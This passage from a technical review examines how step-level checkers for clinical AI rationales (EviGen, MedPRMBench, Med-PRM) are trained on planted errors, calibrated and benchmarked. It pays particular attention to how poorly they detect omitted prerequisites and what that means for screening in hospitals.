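*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to rationales that explain a prediction. The system, from Duke University, searches a patient's records for passages that help predict an outcome, such as death within a year of leaving hospital. A language model then writes a rationale that quotes those passages. Each passage has an *attribution score*, a positive or negative number that shows how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The verifier, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, reads the rationale and the evidence.

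The training set covers 1,800 patients, with three sound rationales for each and 30 corrupted versions of every sound one. That makes 167,400 rationales in total. GPT-4o-mini corrupted between three and seven steps in each flawed version, using five types of error:

- **Hallucination:** a clinical claim that the evidence doesn't contain.
- **Factual inaccuracy:** a changed number, date or clinical detail.
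- **Unhelpfulness:** a vague or speculative statement in place of a specific one.
- **Attribution distortion:** an attribution score with the wrong sign or size.
- **Provenance break:** a citation that points to the wrong document.

The last two are specific to EviGen's format. Ordinary software could catch them by comparing the rationale with the evidence list, so they may be easier to detect than the clinical errors. Li and colleagues don't break down detection by error type.

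They paraphrased each uncorrupted step with 40% probability to stop the verifier from matching surface patterns. They also deleted one or two uncorrupted steps from a quarter of the flawed versions.

The sound rationales are a weak point because EviGen's own language model wrote them. The researchers labelled every step correct and describe no screening. In their evaluation, only 53% to 65% of the system's rationales about mortality passed every check of quotation and reasoning, depending on the language model. Failing one of the 22 checks was enough to fail a rationale, so the share of bad steps is much smaller than the share of failed rationales. Still, the verifier probably learned from some flawed steps labelled correct, the problem that Kawabata and Sugawara identified.

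Each step is labelled either "correct" or with the name of an error type, so the clinician can see what kind of problem to look for in a flagged step. The verifier named the right type for 88.2% of the corrupted steps it flagged. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that error types can help in mathematics too. Its checker first looks for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the results to score the step. It scored 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of step-level error detection, against 65.5 for the previous best, with a third as much training data.

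EviGen's verifier ranked steps very well, with an AUROC of 0.978. This means that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one 97.8% of the time. For whole rationales, the verifier scored the sound version above a corrupted one in 98.8% of pairs. The note checker's result was also 98.8%, but the match is a coincidence. EviGen's test was easier because the sound rationale only had to score higher than one flawed version at a time, while the sound note had to score higher than all of its flawed versions at once.

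### Turning scores into probabilities

A checker can rank steps well and still give misleading probabilities. Its scores are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of steps scored at 0.8 are correct. A flagging threshold such as 0.5 is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated.

EviGen's raw scores were badly calibrated. The average gap between score and observed frequency, called the expected calibration error, was 0.780. Li and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters:

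calibrated score = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the raw score, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. On 200 patients held out from training, the best fit was a = 1.648 and b = 10.41. Working backwards from these values and the published medians shows how much the correction changed:

| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Median corrupted step | 0.13% | 37.5% |
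| Threshold for a flag | 0.18% | 50% |
| Median correct step | 1.3% | 96.3% |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores, the verifier would have flagged nearly every step. The raw scores already ranked the steps correctly, and Platt scaling preserves that ranking, so the AUROC is unchanged. After scaling, the calibration error was 0.028.

At the 0.5 threshold, the verifier's F1 was 0.947. Li and colleagues present this as a measure of error detection, which suggests they calculated it for corrupted steps, but they don't say so outright. If it is the F1 for corrupted steps, the verifier caught at least about 90% of the planted errors, and at least about 90% of its flags were right. If they calculated F1 for correct steps instead, the result is much weaker. About four-fifths of the test steps were correct, so a verifier that never flagged anything would score 0.89, and one that scored 0.947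 could miss up to 45% of the planted errors.

The calibration also depends on how common errors are. The researchers fitted it on rationales in which about a fifth of the steps were corrupted. Suppose only 2% of the steps in real rationales are wrong, and the verifier otherwise behaves the same way. A step with a calibrated score of 0.5 would then be correct about 92% of the time, and most flags near the threshold would be false alarms. A hospital would have to recalibrate the verifier on its own rationales, which would require clinicians to label some of them.

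### How the two checkers treat omissions

The note checker has a separate score for completeness, trained on labels that are negative only when content has been deleted. The overall score is the product of all the scores, so a low completeness score lowers it. A penalty like this can offset the advantage shorter text gets from multiplying scores.

However, the signal is noisy because the researchers deleted sentences at random, and some of those sentences may have been unnecessary restatements. Wang and colleagues give two examples of the checker apparently detecting an omission. It gave a completeness score of 0.11 to a plan for neck strain that left out an MRI scan, and 0.02 to a plan for hepatitis C that left out a liver ultrasound. But each plan also contained a false statement about the same problem, so it is unclear which flaw lowered the score.

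EviGen's completeness label is negative if any step in the section is corrupted or deleted, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of flaw. The version of the veltracin rationale with a clearance of 62 would therefore get a negative label even though no step is missing. Li and colleagues also deleted steps only from rationales that already had at least three corrupted steps, so the verifier's training data included no rationale whose only flaw was a missing step.

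This leaves very little to learn from. Suppose a rationale has 28 steps in four equal sections, and GPT-4o-mini corrupts five steps at random. On average, about three of the four sections contain a corrupted step and so get a negative label. Only a quarter of the flawed versions have deletions, and about three-quarters of those deletions fall in a section that is already negative. Deletions alone would account for roughly 3% of the negative section labels.

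The verifier could do well on the other 97% without detecting missing content. During training, the true label of each step comes before the completeness label in the text, so the verifier could usually predict a negative completeness label by checking whether an earlier label in the section was negative. That shortcut doesn't work for the note checker, because its completeness label stays positive when a sentence is false.

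Even a good completeness score would have little effect in EviGen, because Li and colleagues calculate the overall score by multiplying only the scores of the written steps. Omission is also not one of the five named error types. A deletion can produce only the general "negative" label, which the system discards when it names an error.

Both checkers do learn about one type of error similar to omission, the "unhelpful" step, which replaces specific content with something vague, such as "Her kidney function has been considered" in place of the clearance. The information is missing, but there is still a sentence to label.

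Neither paper reports recall on deletions alone, and we can't infer it from the main results, because a checker could achieve most of them without detecting any deletions. Deletions made up about 26% of the errors in the flawed notes, and most of those notes had other errors that would lower their scores. In EviGen, every flawed rationale had at least three corrupted steps, and the step-level results measure whether the verifier recognizes those steps.

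The same gap exists outside medicine. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, 869 of the 20,000 training examples have a missing prerequisite, but the paper gives no results by error type. To fill the gap, researchers would need test rationales whose only flaw is a missing necessary step, along with intact ones to measure false alarms.

### What makes a planted error plausible

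A checker learns little about reading charts from an error that is obvious from the rationale alone. If the veltracin rationale gave the patient's clearance as 6,200 mL/min, the checker could reject it without looking at her record. A value of 62 is believable, so the checker has to compare it with the chart. The error also has to change the dose. A clearance of 28 would also be false, but it is still below 30, so the dose would stay the same.

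The surrounding text can also reveal an error. In the worked example, the rationale states a false clearance of 62 but recommends 200 mg, which makes sense only for a clearance below 30. A checker could detect the mismatch without opening the chart. A model that used a clearance of 62 would recommend 400 mg, so the builder has to change the dose as well to make the error plausible.

Random deletion also tends to produce omissions that are easier to notice than the dangerous ones. Removing the two kidney sentences leaves a rationale that states a usual dose of 400 mg and then recommends 200 mg for no apparent reason. A model that had skipped the kidney check would recommend 400 mg, and nothing in its rationale would look wrong.

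*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* solves this for formal logic. Its software changes one step and then recalculates every later step as if the change were true. For most error types, it also discards the example if the changed conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, since the "error" would then be valid reasoning. In one example of a missing prerequisite, the flawed version skips a fact that one of its steps requires, but both versions conclude that a baker called Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery. This matches the case of the veltracin patient with a clearance of 62, whose dose is right although nobody checked.

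The recalculated steps need labels too, even though they follow from the false one. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* labels the first error and everything after it as wrong. The note checker's rules give a minus only to the planted errors, so a recalculated dose would need its own rule.

Errors like these can be hard to locate. On 100 rationales from the same software, GPT-5 classified 87% of the steps correctly but identified the first unsupported step in only 58% of the rationales. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94% and 83%. Clinical text is harder to corrupt this way because no program can recalculate a treatment plan. A language model would have to rewrite the later steps, and someone would have to check the result.

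### Learning the style of the corrupting model

In each clinical training set, a single model inserted all the errors: Gemini Pro 1.5 for the notes and GPT-4o-mini for EviGen. A checker trained on either set might therefore learn to spot that model's errors in particular and be less accurate on errors from other sources.

Paraphrasing reduces this risk because it gives the checker correct sentences in the corrupting model's style. But both papers describe paraphrases only in flawed versions. If the sound versions contain none, a paraphrased sentence still indicates that the text contains an error elsewhere, and the checker could use this to predict the end-of-note label. Paraphrasing the sound versions too would remove this clue.

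The note checker's main test doesn't rule this problem out. LLaMA-Clinic wrote the sound notes, and the researchers planted errors the same way they had for training, so the false sentences probably stood out in style as well as content.

Planted errors can also fail to prepare a model for natural ones even when both are worded the same way. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice and fix mistakes in four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They studied the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to imitate them. For multiplication, the program exactly reproduced more than 95% of a sample of natural errors when given 10,000 tries at each.

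The models learned to recognize the planted errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the recognition rate fell from 83% to 20% for a Gemma model, but only from 100% to 78% for the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to context, since natural errors occur where the model is prone to make them, whereas the program put errors in random places.

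This experiment is only partly relevant to clinical checkers. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing solutions of the kind they would write themselves. A model may be especially likely to accept its own typical errors, and a separate checker might not share that weakness. The results do show that a wide range of realistic errors doesn't guarantee success on natural text.

Prompting a language model to write the errors may not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced errors that looked unnatural. Physicians inspected the planted errors in the note checker's training data, which should have caught the most obvious cases.

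A direct test for dependence on style would keep the same sound rationales but have a different model, or clinicians, plant the errors. A sharp fall in the checker's recall would mean it had been relying on the style of the model that planted the original errors. Neither clinical paper reports such a test.

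## Benchmark results on planted clinical errors

The note checker and EviGen's verifier were both trained on rationales with deleted steps, but neither team reports how many deletions its checker caught. On MedPRMBench, a medical benchmark from 2026, a different checker caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 53.4% of deleted prerequisites. The benchmark's method comes from mathematics.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

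ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution, using errors that models made on their own. A process reward model typically picks the first step it scores below 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. ProcessBench labels every error only as "wrong", so its results can't show which kinds of error a checker misses.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to get results by error type. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K, planting errors of eight types, including false statements, contradictions and missing prerequisites. A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions, which a checker should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the cases and found the change correct in more than 92% of them.

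Both PRMBench and MedPRMBench use a measure called PRMScore, which averages two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for sound steps

Unlike ProcessBench's F1, each F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a rationale has ten steps, four of them wrong, and a checker flags three of the wrong steps and one sound step. Precision and recall are both 3/4 for the wrong steps and 5/6 for the sound ones, which gives a PRMScore of 79%. A checker that flagged nothing would score about 38%, and one that guessed at random would score about 49%.

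People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, and the best of the 25 models that Song and colleagues tested scored 68.8. In *GPRM* (November 2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported 74.6 for a 14-billion-parameter checker that reads the steps before and after the one it is judging. The same checker scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, below the 87.9 they list for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, prompted as a judge.

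The new checker scored 80.3 on false statements, close to the human score of 84.8. On missing prerequisites, it scored 65.9 and people scored 81.6. People found the two types about equally difficult, but the checker did much worse on missing prerequisites.

### How MedPRMBench plants errors

*MedPRMBench* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medicine. It draws questions from seven existing collections: MedQA, MedMCQA, MMLU-Medical, PubMedQA, MedExpQA, MedXpertQA and MedCaseReasoning. It includes only those that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in at least four of eight attempts.

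Experts wrote the reasoning in MedCaseReasoning, which supplies 57% of the test questions. For the other six collections, strong language models wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept the first one that reached the right answer.

The researchers then converted each model-written rationale into a graph. Three models extracted links between facts, such as "invasive ductal carcinoma – is treated with – trastuzumab", and the researchers kept the links that at least two models found. They discarded everything unconnected to the answer, along with any direct link that only shortened a longer path. Another model checked that the remaining facts were enough to reach the answer. The researchers then turned the graph back into a list of steps.

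The expert-written rationales did not use the graph, but each step in both groups has two annotations. One records how much harm an error in the step could do, and the other records whether the next step depends on that step. In the veltracin example, the patient's clearance would count as a prerequisite for the dose.

These annotations helped Wu and colleagues choose where to plant 14 types of error. To remove a safety check, for instance, they looked for steps where a mistake could seriously harm the patient. They did not compare this method with choosing steps at random, so it is unclear whether it produces better test cases.

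The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a sound and a flawed rationale, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. Another 6,870 questions are for training. Language models wrote the flawed rationales, each with one to three types of error. On average, about three of the ten steps in a flawed rationale are wrong.

### Which step is wrong when a prerequisite is missing

MedPRMBench puts the label for a missing prerequisite on the step that goes ahead without it. The instructions to the models that planted the errors give the example of a woman who may have a blood clot in her lungs and needs a CT scan with contrast dye. The dye can damage the kidneys, and her last kidney test was three months ago. The sound rationale calls for a new kidney test and a check for earlier reactions to the dye. The flawed version says she has no known allergies and should go straight to the scan, and that sentence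 is labeled "wrong".

Software then compares the two versions and marks every new or reworded step in the flawed one as an error. Physicians could correct these labels later. The researchers discard the example if none of the remaining steps has changed.

This rule excludes the hardest omissions. For example, the correct dose for the veltracin patient with a clearance of 62 is 400 mg. Deleting the two sentences about her kidneys leaves the other three unchanged, so the software would find no changed step and the example would be dropped. The same would happen if someone deleted a follow-up test from the end of a plan. If the kidney sentences were deleted for the patient with a clearance of 24, the recommendation would have to change from 200 mg to 400 mg, so that example could stay.

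Every "deleted prerequisite" in the benchmark therefore comes with at least one new or reworded sentence, which can reveal the omission. In one published example, the sound rationale cites blood tests to rule out hemolysis, the premature destruction of red blood cells. The flawed version includes the words "proceed under the assumption that hemolysis is not the primary driver". A checker could learn to flag the phrase "under the assumption" without knowing which tests the case requires. Recall on these examples probably overstates how often the checker would detect a missing step when no new wording hinted at it.

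### Review by 86 physicians

Eighty-six practising physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the original rationales and the labels on the planted errors. One physician reviewed each record and another checked the review. The physicians found mistakes in 12.2% of the original rationales, and the checking physicians corrected 17.1% of the reviews.

Mistakes turned up in 17.7% of the expert-written rationales but only 5.3% of the model-written ones. This may be partly because the model-written rationales were chosen from those that had reached the right answer.

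To measure agreement, the researchers had two physicians independently review the same 1,000 expert-written cases. Their labels matched on 84.7% of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa is 0.69, which indicates substantial agreement and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the steps. However, both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and the researchers counted them as agreeing whenever both accepted a proposal. Physicians who had to label the steps from scratch would probably have agreed less often.

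Three language models then voted on the physicians' corrections, and the researchers dropped the 1,600 records, out of 14,981, in which the models rejected a correction. This may have removed some of the cases on which physicians and models disagree most. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in these votes and were also among the judges the benchmark tested, so the filter could have raised their scores.

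The review improved the training data. Wu and colleagues trained checkers on reviewed and unreviewed versions of the same questions, three times each. Without the review, the checkers caught 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and raised false alarms on 5.6% of clean rationales instead of 2.1%.

### Main results and operating points

The researchers trained their own checker from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on the benchmark's training questions. They also tested general-purpose models, medical models and Med-PRM, an earlier medical checker whose training labels came from a judge with access to reference documents. These are some of the results on the flawed rationales:

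| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the best prompted judge, 11 points behind the trained checker. GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the wrong steps, but the trained checker scored higher because it wrongly flagged only about 5% of sound steps, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4.

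Each row of the table shows a checker's *operating point*, its balance between catching errors and accepting sound steps. QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, caught more errors than any other checker in the table, but only because it flagged nearly every step. In a rationale with six sound steps and four wrong ones, it would flag between three and four of the wrong steps and five of the sound ones, so a clinician would learn almost nothing from its flags. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted nearly every step and missed nine errors in ten.

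Checkers with almost the same PRMScore can also differ in ways that matter to a clinician. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with a model half the size, which scored 86.4 instead of 86.6. It caught 83.0% of wrong steps, seven points more than the larger model, but raised a false alarm on 6.0% of clean rationales instead of 2.0%. A hospital that expects most rationales to be sound might prefer the larger model, even though it misses more errors. PRMScore doesn't count clean rationales, so the hospital can't use it to make this choice.

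The trained checker also flags sound steps more often in flawed rationales than in clean ones. Only 2.0% of clean rationales had at least one false alarm, but about a third would have if the checker had flagged their sound steps as often as it does those in flawed rationales. Some of the extra flags may be reasonable, because a step that was sound in the original can depend on a planted error in the flawed version.

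The comparison with prompted judges is not entirely fair. The trained checker had seen thousands of errors planted by the same method. The judges received instructions to "evaluate each step independently" and a single worked example, in which every step was sound. A judge following these instructions could easily overlook a missing prerequisite, because finding one requires comparing steps. Better instructions might raise the judges' scores considerably, as definitions of the error types did in Park and colleagues' experiment.

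Asking each of four judges the same question five times and combining its answers raised its score by less than one point on a subset of 800 questions. None of the judges is among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the gap between trained and prompted checkers may now be smaller.

### Recall by type of error

The trained checker's recall varied widely across the 14 types of planted error:

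| Planted error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Wrong number or calculation | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Misleading distractor | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented information | 86.4% |
| Confident contradiction of the case | 86.3% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| Knowledge that doesn't apply to this patient | 81.0% |
| Confused timing or cause | 73.6% |
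| Contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Prerequisite deleted | 53.4% |

The checker missed nearly half of the deleted prerequisites, which had the lowest recall by almost 14 points, and almost a third of the removed safety checks, which had the third lowest. Errors that omit nothing can also be hard to catch. Recall on false medical facts, which a checker can recognize only if it knows the true ones, was slightly lower than on removed safety checks.

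The benchmark's more prominent results by type hide this weakness because they group whole rationales by the errors they contain and score every step. On rationales with a deleted prerequisite, the trained checker's PRMScore was 84.1, close to its overall score of 86.6. But most of these rationales also contain other errors, and catching those also raises the score. The recall figures in the table count only the steps that physicians assigned to each type.

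In rationales with a deleted prerequisite, GPT-5.4, a prompted judge, caught 75.1% of all errors, compared with 68.2% for the trained checker, but it also flagged about six times as many sound steps. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the prompted judges caught the missing prerequisite itself, so it isn't clear which of the two is better at noticing it.

The 97.5% recall for wrong numbers is less reassuring than it seems, because anyone could spot the error in the published example without reading the case. The rationale converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm. The false veltracin clearance is harder to catch because only the chart shows that it is wrong. The benchmark's closest error type is a confident contradiction of the case, with a recall of 86.3%. The instructions for planting those errors call for words such as "definitively" and "clearly confirms", which could reveal the error.

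The trained checker caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in expert-written rationales but only 69.1% in model-written ones. In use, a checker would mostly read model-written text.

### How much the checker uses the case

A checker for dosing has to compare each statement with the patient's record. Wu and colleagues tested how much their checker relies on the case by replacing each question with an unrelated one from the same collection and leaving the rationales unchanged. A rationale about a woman with anemia might then accompany a question about a man with chest pain.

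The checker's verdict stayed the same on 96.7% of steps. Many of these verdicts should have changed, because a step that cites the first patient's test results has no basis in the second patient's case. Steps that state general medical knowledge hold for any patient, but they are unlikely to account for nearly all of the unchanged verdicts.

The result was similar for errors that depend on who the patient is. After the swap, the verdict stayed the same on 96.6% of steps with knowledge that doesn't apply to the patient and on 92.7% of steps with a removed safety check. The researchers caution that the swap measures sensitivity to the question, not accuracy, because the original labels may no longer be right. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the checker bases most of its verdicts on the rationale alone.

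The researchers also tested whether wording alone could reveal the errors. They trained a simple program to judge each step only by which words it contained, without seeing the question or the other steps. Even with sound and wrong steps matched for length and position, the program reached a PRMScore of 67.6, where guessing would score about 50. Planted errors in this benchmark therefore tend to contain telltale words, a risk that the note checker and EviGen's verifier also face.

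This would be a serious weakness in the veltracin patient's case. If the checker barely uses the chart, it can't distinguish a false clearance of 62 from a true one or determine whether her dose needs adjusting for kidney function.

### Adding training examples of one type

To test whether more training examples of errors such as missing steps would help, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of checkers on the same number of questions. One checker in each pair saw no examples of a given error type, and the other saw most of them. The table shows the change in results, in percentage points, when the examples were included.

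| Error type | Examples included | Change in recall on that type | Change in false alarms on clean rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check removed | 1,416 | +20.2 | +1.6 |
| False medical fact | 2,363 | +10.1 | +1.3 |
| Prerequisite deleted | 1,098 | +7.4 | +1.3 |
| Confused timing or cause | 1,307 | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 1,466 | −2.6 | +0.5 |

Examples of removed safety checks helped almost three times as much as examples of deleted prerequisites, with a similar increase in false alarms. This may be because a rule such as "check for allergies before prescribing" applies to many patients, while prerequisites vary more from case to case, so an example of one deleted prerequisite may not help the checker much in finding another. The experiment can't confirm this, because most of the examples also contained other types of error.

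The training examples also made the checker slightly better at ranking wrong steps below sound ones. Ranking doesn't depend on the flagging threshold, so the gain on deleted prerequisites was not simply a result of flagging more steps. Adding the examples changed the overall PRMScore by no more than 0.01 points, so a developer who chose training data by PRMScore would have seen no reason to include them.

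If 100 of 1,000 rationales lack a prerequisite, the added examples would catch about 7 more of them and produce about 12 more false alarms. If only 10 lack one, they would catch about one more and produce 13 more false alarms.

### Transfer between medicine and mathematics

Medical training data is expensive, so it would help if checkers trained on mathematics also worked on clinical text. Wu and colleagues tested six mathematical or general PRMs on their medical benchmark. To rule out failures caused by a faulty set-up, they first ran each PRM on ProcessBench and reported medical results only for the three that came close to their published scores there.

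| Checker | Main training data | ProcessBench F1 | MedPRMBench PRMScore | Wrong medical steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MedPRMBench | Medicine | 55.3 | 86.6 | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 56.4 | 43.3 | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 73.1 | 62.7 | 31.7% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Mathematics | 28.6 | 42.5 | 5.5% |

The medical checker did about as well on ProcessBench as the PRM checker trained on PRM800K, and the small difference could be due to chance. But the PRM800K checker caught fewer than one in twenty medical errors. Its medical PRMScore was 43.3, only slightly above the 38.5 that a checker would get by never flagging anything. Even the strongest mathematical checker missed more than two-thirds of the medical errors.

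Medical training seems to have taught the medical checker something general about spotting wrong steps. Before training, the same language model scored at most 10.8 on ProcessBench with the same scoring method. On PRMBench, the researchers adjusted the untrained model's threshold so that it accepted as many sound steps as the trained checker, and it caught about 8% of the mathematical errors. The trained checker caught more, but still only 24.7%. Missing conditions were among its weakest error types there too.

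The medical checker started from a newer, general-purpose language model, while two of the three mathematical checkers started from a model specialized in mathematics, which may have known little medicine. It is therefore too early to conclude that medical data is better for training checkers in general. When the researchers repeated the medical training with Llama 3.1 8B, the checker scored slightly higher on medical errors, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench, so the transfer to mathematics depends heavily on the original model, perhaps on how much mathematics it already knew. A fair test would train one copy of a model on medical data and another on an equal amount of mathematical data, then test both on both subjects.

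The practical lesson for clinical use is firmer: a high score on ProcessBench is no guarantee that a checker can find medical errors.

### Screening 1,000 rationales

Suppose a hospital uses a checker like this one to screen 1,000 rationales, 100 of which are each missing one prerequisite. The checker flags 53% of the flawed rationales and 2% of the sound ones. It therefore catches 53 omissions, misses 47, and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 sound rationales, so about three-quarters of its flags are correct.

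If only 10 of 1,000 rationales lack a prerequisite, the checker catches about 5 of them. It also wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 sound rationales, so only about one flag in five is correct.

| | 100 flawed | 10 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 53 | 5 |
| Omissions missed | 47 | 5 |
| Sound rationales flagged | 18 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 21% |
| Share of unflagged rationales with an omission | 5.1% | 0.5% |

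More generally, if q is the share of rationales with an omission, r the checker's recall and f its false alarm rate on clean rationales, then

share of flags that are right = r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

The last row of the table matters most to a clinician who sees no flag. A rationale with a 10% or 1% chance of lacking a prerequisite before screening has roughly half that chance after it passes the checker. An unflagged rationale is therefore only somewhat safer than an unscreened one, and it would be a mistake for a clinician to stop checking kidney function because the checker raised no flag.

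These calculations depend on several simplifications:

- **One omission and no other flaw.** The 53% is the share of individual steps caught, and the example treats it as the share of rationales. A real rationale might have other errors that attract a flag, or the checker might flag the wrong step and still prompt a clinician to look again.
- **Omissions like the planted ones.** The benchmark's omissions leave a reworded sentence behind. If the checker caught only 30% of silent omissions, it would find 30 of the 100 and miss 70.
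- **The same false alarm rate in practice.** Physicians had reviewed the benchmark's clean rationales, and real ones are likely to be messier. In Fox and colleagues' work on clinical notes, one method's false alarm rate rose to 22% on real notes. At that rate, the checker in this example would wrongly flag 198 of the 900 sound rationales, and only about a fifth of its flags would be right even with 100 omissions to find.

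## Checkers that look up guidelines and evidence

The checker that Wu and colleagues trained on MedPRMBench had no reference texts to consult, and it missed about a third of the false medical facts in the test. Other developers give their checkers such texts, which helps them catch false statements about medicine. But when a rationale omits a step, the checker has no statement to look up, and researchers have so far traced only a small gain to the texts themselves.

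### How Med-PRM works

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) presents a PRM that reads passages from medical references before it scores a rationale. The system searches four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, texts on rare diseases, and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. It searches once per question, not once per step, using the question followed by a whole rationale as the query. The search returns 100 passages from each collection, and a second model ranks all 400 and keeps the best 32. Med-PRM has room for about 3,000 tokens of passages, and all 32 fit only if they average 96 tokens or fewer, so many of the lower-ranked ones are probably left out.

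To make training labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the passages, the question, the correct answer and a rationale, then marked each step 1, or 0 if it was incoherent or had no basis in medical evidence. Labelling cost about $20 in total. It required an answer key, which is available for exam questions but not for new patients.

The researchers sampled 16 rationales for each of about 11,700 questions, mostly from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. They dropped rationales with fewer than three steps or more than nine. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the label after each step, with the passages placed before the question.

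In use, another model writes up to 64 rationales for a question, and the system runs one search with a randomly chosen rationale in the query. Med-PRM scores every step, and each rationale gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system can keep the answer of the highest-scoring rationale (best-of-64), or it can take a weighted vote by adding up the scores of the rationales behind each answer and picking the answer with the highest total.

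In one example from the paper, a rationale about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid attributes the excess fluid to posterior urethral valves, a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract. A retrieved passage states that this blockage leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores stayed high through step 4 and dropped sharply at step 5, where the false claim appears. A PRM trained on continuations, without passages, scored the same step fairly high.

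### Results on medical questions

Yun and colleagues tested Med-PRM on seven sets of medical questions. These are the average accuracies when Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 rationales per question:

| Checker | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| PRM with continuation labels, soft rule | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| PRM with continuation labels, hard rule | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| MedS3, an earlier medical PRM | 68.8% | 70.9% |

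A single rationale was right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote with no checker reached 70.0%. Med-PRM was therefore the only one of the four that beat the majority vote in best-of-64.

The most prominent result is 80.35% on MedQA, using rationales from Meerkat, an 8-billion-parameter medical model. No model of this size had passed 80% before. Meerkat's single rationales averaged 66.65%. Majority voting accounted for 9.4 points of the 13.7-point gain, and Med-PRM added the other 4.3.

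Yun and colleagues also trained a version without retrieval, which did better than the PRMs trained on continuation labels and worse than the full system. They show this in a graph without giving figures. In the table, the full system beat the better of the two continuation-trained PRMs by 3.4 points in best-of-64 and 1.7 points in the weighted vote, so retrieval must account for less than that. The rest came from replacing continuation labels with a judge's labels. The comparison doesn't show whether the passages matter more when Gemini labels the steps or when Med-PRM scores them.

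Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with human judgments. Two medical students and a physician marked 180 steps from six questions, and their marks correlated with Gemini's labels at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For labels from continuations, the correlation dropped to between 0.31 and 0.34 on the hard questions, where the model rarely reached the right answer from any starting point. Six questions is a very small sample, and the instructions covered accuracy, relevance and coherence but not missing steps.

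### Med-PRM on an independent benchmark

These results show that Med-PRM helps pick correct answers, but it did poorly on MedPRMBench, which tests whether a checker can identify the wrong steps. It flagged most of the wrong steps but also most of the sound ones. In an average flawed rationale, it would flag about 2.8 wrong steps and 3.8 sound ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

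The test may have been unfair to Med-PRM. Wu and colleagues describe its input as the question and the rationale, so it may have run without the passages it was trained to use. They also applied a fixed threshold of 0.5 to its scores, which its developers had used only for ranking and weighting. If all scores are too low, ranking and weighting suffer little, but a threshold turns the low scores into false alarms, as it would have with EviGen's verifier before calibration. Running Med-PRM again with passages and a calibrated threshold would show how much of the weakness remains.

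The two checkers trade places when the task is to choose answers. Both teams had the same three models write 64 rationales for each MedQA question and weighted the votes by the weakest step's score:

| Rationales from | Majority vote, then with Med-PRM | Majority vote, then with the MedPRMBench checker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% → 78.2% | 75.1% → 76.1% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 75.6% → 79.9% | 78.0% → 79.1% |
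| Meerkat 8B | 76.0% → 80.4% | 75.8% → 76.0% |

Med-PRM added between 3.4 and 4.3 points, while the checker that was far better at finding planted errors added about 1 point or less. Each team sampled its own rationales, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. One likely reason for the reversal is that Gemini was given the correct answers when it labelled Med-PRM's training steps, which would train Med-PRM to recognize reasoning that leads to right answers.

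### A checker that runs its own searches

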